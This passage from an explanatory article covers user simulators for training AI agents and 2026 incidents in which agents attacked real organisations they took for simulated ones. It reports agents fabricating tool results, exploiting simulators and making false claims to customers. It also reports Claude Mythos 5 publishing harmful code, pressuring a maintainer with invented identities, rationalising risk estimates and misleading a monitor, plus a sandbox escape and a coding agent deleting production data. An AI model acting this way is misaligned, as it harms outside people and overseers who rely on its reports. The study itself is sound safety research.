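In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the human customer gave only a name and postcode when asked for details and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, said without being asked again that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. People also used more accusatory language, while simulators politely suggested something else. This difference is the least certain, because the researchers counted such phrases in all messages, not only in those that followed an error by the agent.

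The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, so they made the test easier. Its success rate was lower than with real people for four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions, rather than to greater realism.

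They also combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover the dimensions above, one compares the agent's success rates on easy and hard tasks, and one compares the customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

A simulated user with a low index can still produce test results close to those with real people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3, but on tasks of similar difficulty the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by about 8 percentage points on average. Success rates with different groups of people differed from each other by at least as much. As with learned transition models, some errors matter much more than others. An error in simulating a customer's politeness, for example, may have little effect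 on whether the agent books the right flight.

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

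The reward was also unreliable. Human customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and judged 33% of the conversations it scored as successes failures or only partial successes. The comparison of success rates is still informative because the same scoring applied to both groups. However, the participants were paid to play a role, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English, so other customers may behave differently.

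### Which simulators produce better assistants

A simulator that makes tests too easy might still be useful for training. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators. They built every simulator from the same larger model, either by prompting it to play a user or by fine-tuning it on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two other language models scored each training conversation.

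They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

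Each assistant also held conversations with simulators that it had not trained with, including a second one fine-tuned on later conversations. The judges' average scores out of 100 were:

| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator | With the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| trained with role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
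| trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would think the two trained assistants equally good. Even the fine-tuned simulators overrated the assistant trained with role-playing, scoring it 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people had no preference between them.

Suh and colleagues came close to isolating the start state by keeping the role-playing simulator but replacing its first message with one from a real user. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained this way beat the one trained with simulated first messages 55.2% of the time. It lost 60.0% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, so realistic openings helped but did not make up for unrealistic replies. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both come from WildChat,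 but the human study does not have this weakness.

A larger simulator improved the assistant only if the simulator was fine-tuned on real messages. Fine-tuning helped most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

### Calibrating the simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, also train the simulator before they train the agent. They first prove a version of the simulation lemma for a conversation of H turns. If δᵢ is the average L1 error in the simulated user's reply at turn i, and no reward exceeds R_max in size, then

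|real return − simulated return| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i = 0 to H − 1.

If the error is the same at every turn, the bound grows with the square of the number of turns, just as the simulation lemma's bound grows with the square of the horizon. For seven turns with an error of 0.1 at each, the bound is 2.8 R_max, compared with a highest possible return of 7 R_max. In the paper's experiments, however, the agent receives a single reward at the end, so the same argument gives a bound that grows only linearly with the number of turns.

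They trained a small agent to edit documents and to teach mathematics. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a reference text:

| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| fixed records of conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| interaction with a role-playing simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| interaction with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

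In editing, the agent performed worse after training with the role-playing simulator than with no training, and calibrating the simulator removed this deficit. In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators was small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour, but the "human" conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing a user. The same model played the user in the final tests, so the results include no real people. They show that an agent does better when the simulated user it trains with resembles the one it is tested with.

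In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a language model cannot distinguish its messages from a real user's. Human evaluators also preferred the resulting simulator to those from earlier methods. But simulators can learn to exploit such a judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), simulators trained to satisfy a small judge model learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and put several possible answers in brackets. A length-based reward only led to other tricks. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, but it was too expensive to use in training.

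### Four kinds of gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose that researchers sort such differences into four kinds, as roboticists do:

- **Observation:** the agent receives typing errors, unfamiliar languages or irrelevant text that training did not include.
- **Action:** the real set of tools contains duplicates or confusingly similar ones.
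- **Transition:** real tools time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data.
- **Reward:** training ignores costs that matter in use, such as delays and fees.

Liu and colleagues give measurements for observations but not for transitions, where they only describe likely failures and possible tests. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the error rate of tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the software required English ones.

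The classification also omits two parts of the environment model. The discount factor appears in their definition of an MDP but not among the gaps, and the start-state distribution appears in neither. An agent trained on conversations of at most five turns may do badly in longer ones even if every simulated reply is realistic, and an agent trained only on requests it can fulfil may do badly when it should refuse. The four kinds of gap also don't cover an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

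Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured all four kinds on 21 models, starting from 199 short tasks. Changes to observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, changes to the set of tools usually by 10 to 20, transition errors by about 30, and "reward" changes by about 40. The "reward" changes give tools misleading names or descriptions, so they mostly test whether the agent reads these carefully. They do not alter the reward as defined here. In one typical error, the agent chose a tool with "fast" in its name although the tool's description listed a higher cost.

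In the test of transitions, the first tool call always returned an error, and the agent earned full credit if it then made the correct call. The test is narrow because each task has only one failure and needs no long recovery. It also rewards the agent for repeating a call that was refused for lack of authorisation, which would often be pointless in a real system. Larger models did not consistently do better, but the test covered only models of up to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's older o4-mini, so it does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 recover.

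### Training with faulty tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also applied domain randomisation, training a small model on tasks with altered requests, tool lists and descriptions. The training tasks included no transition errors, yet accuracy after such errors rose from about 32% to 41%. The agent became more persistent, giving up without another call in about 240 cases, down from 380, but it also made more wrong calls, about 462, up from 428.

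*PALADIN* (2025) trains agents on more than 50,000 examples, made by inserting seven classes of tool error into recorded tasks and having GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. *Bench2Robust* (2026) also controls whether the right response is to retry, switch to another tool, or recognise that no available path will work. Without cases where no path works, an agent could learn that persistence always succeeds.

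Agents can also conceal a tool's failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a fault, and in 6% to 26% they confidently reported a result they had never obtained. A second model that checked claims against the tools' output reduced such fabrication. Training with tools that always work could encourage fabrication, because it would not penalize an agent for always reporting a result, but these figures do not establish the cause. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, which looks more like incompetence.

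Designers can vary simulated users too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a method that rewrites precise requests as vague ones, so that the agent learns to ask clarifying questions only when it needs to. Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing simulator random personalities, such as an impatient one. The resulting assistant did better on WildBench than one trained with plain role-playing, but worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

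### Worse performance and exploitation

An agent may do worse with people because it has not learned to handle short, vague or angry messages. It may also have learned to exploit the simulator, for example by getting an over-agreeable user to accept bad work. Evidence for the first problem is fairly strong. In the study with 451 people, agents succeeded less often with people than with most simulators, and in the study with 283 people, one kind of simulated training brought no detectable benefit.

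There is less evidence for exploitation, and it comes mainly from tests with other simulators. *LOGIGEN* compared two temperatures for the simulated customer, where temperature controls how random a language model's wording is. At 0.1, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0, but its results on a separate benchmark got worse. The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints from a predictable customer. The results fit that explanation, but they could also occur if the agent had only become used to one style of customer.

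Wang, Yuan and colleagues warn that an uncalibrated simulated user may accept flawed work or reveal the answer, and that agents learn to exploit this. They do not say whether this caused the fall in their editing score, and they did not count how often either behavior occurred. The reward in that task depended on the final document, so the simulated user's approval alone would not have raised it. A leaked answer would have raised the reward, while early acceptance could have kept the agent from getting useful corrections. The cross-simulator scores of Suh and colleagues are also ambiguous, because the assistant trained with role-playing still did better than the untrained one with every simulator.

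Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the simulated user a wrong answer and checking whether training makes the agent better at getting the user to accept it. Liang and colleagues came close to this in their shop experiments. Their chatbot learned to make false claims to simulated customers, and the claims also misled real participants because they couldn't check them before buying either. A trick learned in simulation can work on people if it depends on a weakness people share, but would probably fail if it depends on one model's predictable wording.

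## Incidents in which agents took real systems for simulated or test ones

An agent can know how both a simulation and the real world work, and still do harm because it is wrong about which one it is in. In an MDP, this is an error about the start state. Breaking into a machine may be a harmless exercise on a sealed-off network, but it can harm a real organisation if the network is connected to the internet. In 2026, language-model agents in several security tests attacked real systems that they described as simulated or as part of the test.

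### Exercises with an open internet connection

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models before release. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could search. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

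Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That break-in had a different cause. The models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those six runs affected the same organisation. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

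Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had overlooked that the fictional company's name in one exercise matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network, but in a handful of runs, models from several of Irregular's customers targeted the real domain instead. Irregular concludes that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could break into it. However, the site's poor protection does not explain why the models tried to break into it.

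### What the models did when their targets looked real

The four models drew different conclusions about the systems they reached:

| Model | Conclusion about its targets | Response |
|---|---|---|
| early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | part of the exercise | tried eight times to abandon the task, but kept attacking when the command failed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but probably part of the exercise | continued in all four runs |
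| Claude Mythos 5 | possibly real at first, then simulated | continued until the session ended |
| internal research model | a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | stopped once it recognised the company |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which published harmful code in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems ran the code, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

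In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information. It withdrew that judgement in its September 2026 alignment assessment and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task, as well as to the faulty set-up. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

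### False information or a convenient belief

We would expect the models to have stopped once they had good reason to think a target was real if they were only misinformed, but to have explained away or ignored that evidence if they tend to believe whatever lets them finish the task.

How much evidence an agent should need before it stops depends on the stakes. Suppose solving the exercise is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and attacking a real organisation is worth −100. If p is the probability that the target is real, continuing is worth (1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only if p is below about 1%. Anthropic reopened the record of Mythos 5's run at one point and asked the model for this probability. It answered 5%, which would make continuing worth −4.05. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to "1 to 2% or less" and added that its next step was not itself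 harmful. It had received no new evidence about the target, so it seems to have adjusted the estimate to suit the action.

Anthropic also showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not seen the false statement about internet access. A model that relies on such a statement should need more evidence before concluding that a system is real.

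An agent whose prompt suggests a simulation should still not need unlimited evidence to conclude that it is on the real internet. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the real internet is about 2.5 times as likely as a simulation. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so the prompt may explain why it dismissed the early signs, but hardly why it still believed at the end that it was in a simulation. Only a near-perfect copy of the internet would produce the same signs. The internal research model concluded that it was in such a copy, but its evidence was more mixed, since some replies arrived implausibly fast for a real connection.

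In further experiments, Anthropic edited the records and let the models continue. When it added signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of samples in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of samples, as it had without the added signs. False information alone does not easily explain this.

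Other edits show that the models' beliefs affected their actions. When a line of output showed unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route, although in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to do so. The internal research model always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did when the statement was that the environment was simulated. Without either statement, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

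Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against the site (67%, down from 69%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. False information therefore explains more of this case than of the Mythos 5 case, though Opus 4.7 almost never checked whether it had permission.

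Recent activity also influenced the models' behavior. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder from Anthropic to leave all systems outside the task alone. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weaker evidence. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the tools' output indicated that it was real. These tools can invent content, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

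An agent's mistaken belief can also mislead the systems meant to detect harm. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. When the monitor saw the same actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### Newer models in a simulated copy

Anthropic tested newer models on simulated exercises that it built to be solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They concluded that it was simulated less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm after reaching that conclusion.

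Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the environment really was a simulation, so a model that noticed this may have been reasoning correctly, unlike the models in the incidents. Another AI system ran each test and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. It is also unclear how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the newer models would mistake a real system for a simulated one, but it does show that they sometimes treat a simulation as permission to do harm, and an agent that cannot reliably recognise a simulation needs a more cautious rule.

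### Tests in which internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident, but it had connected its agents to the internet deliberately. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access so that they could download tools, and the institute did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In July 2026, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

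In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had all the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this belief. One of the model's arguments was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that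 the maintainer was simulated.

They then replayed the incident with simulated responses and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

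This is stronger evidence against false information as the explanation than Anthropic's experiments provide, because the model could state the relevant fact but did not act on it. In Anthropic's experiments, one clear line blocked the original plan. The results may differ partly because that line was in the latest output, not in a summary of earlier work. Five other models also often attacked after acknowledging the harm.

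Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do harm more readily, but one that thinks researchers are judging its conduct may behave better than usual. The low rates may therefore reflect better alignment, a better guess about the test, or both.

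### A coding agent at PocketOS

The same kind of mistake can happen outside security exercises. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production data belonging to the company PocketOS because it assumed the data was in a test environment. The agent only had to be wrong about which copy of the data a command would affect. Deleting production data this way can cause a permanent loss, whereas deleting a test copy usually does little harm.

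The public account of this case comes largely from the company's founder. The case is a plausible example of a wrong environment model, but the account is much weaker evidence about the agent's reasoning than the records that Anthropic and AISI examined.

### How often this happens

The incidents show that capable agents can mistake real systems for simulated ones and do harm, but they do not establish how often this happens in general. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested Mythos 5 were affected, or 21%.

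These figures cover different mixes of models, tasks and opportunities to reach outsiders. They all come from security tests, for which the developers had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Even in controlled tests, the rate depends on what researchers count. Opus 5's 31% in Anthropic's simulation includes any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, while its 1% in AISI's scenarios covers only attempts to deliver harmful code.

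### Beliefs from a prompt and beliefs from training

A false statement in a prompt affects one task, and developers can correct it by changing a sentence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends stating limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. Anthropic also advises evaluators to check that each task is solvable. In one replay, it gave the internal research model permission to abandon a broken task, and the model always did so within four turns of finding its target offline.

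A belief learned in training is harder to correct because it can affect every task. The AISI incident suggests that models may have such a belief, since Mythos 5 called a real person simulated even though AISI had intended it to have internet access. But the challenge took place on a simulated network, so the model had some reason to expect simulated elements.

Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt, because many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was not real. This was true in training, so those episodes gave the model no example of the assumption being false. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which is evidence that training did not consistently reward it.

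A controlled comparison suggests that the choice of training environments also influences biased reasoning. Some environments reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and Anthropic left some of these out of Mythos 5's final training. It later took a version of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more of them. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

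Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It also suspects that training tasks on which models could cheat contributed. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws, the model became willing, in simulations, to attack outside systems. If the same process contributed to the real incidents, part of the cause was a wrong reward in training, which a more accurate prompt would not correct.
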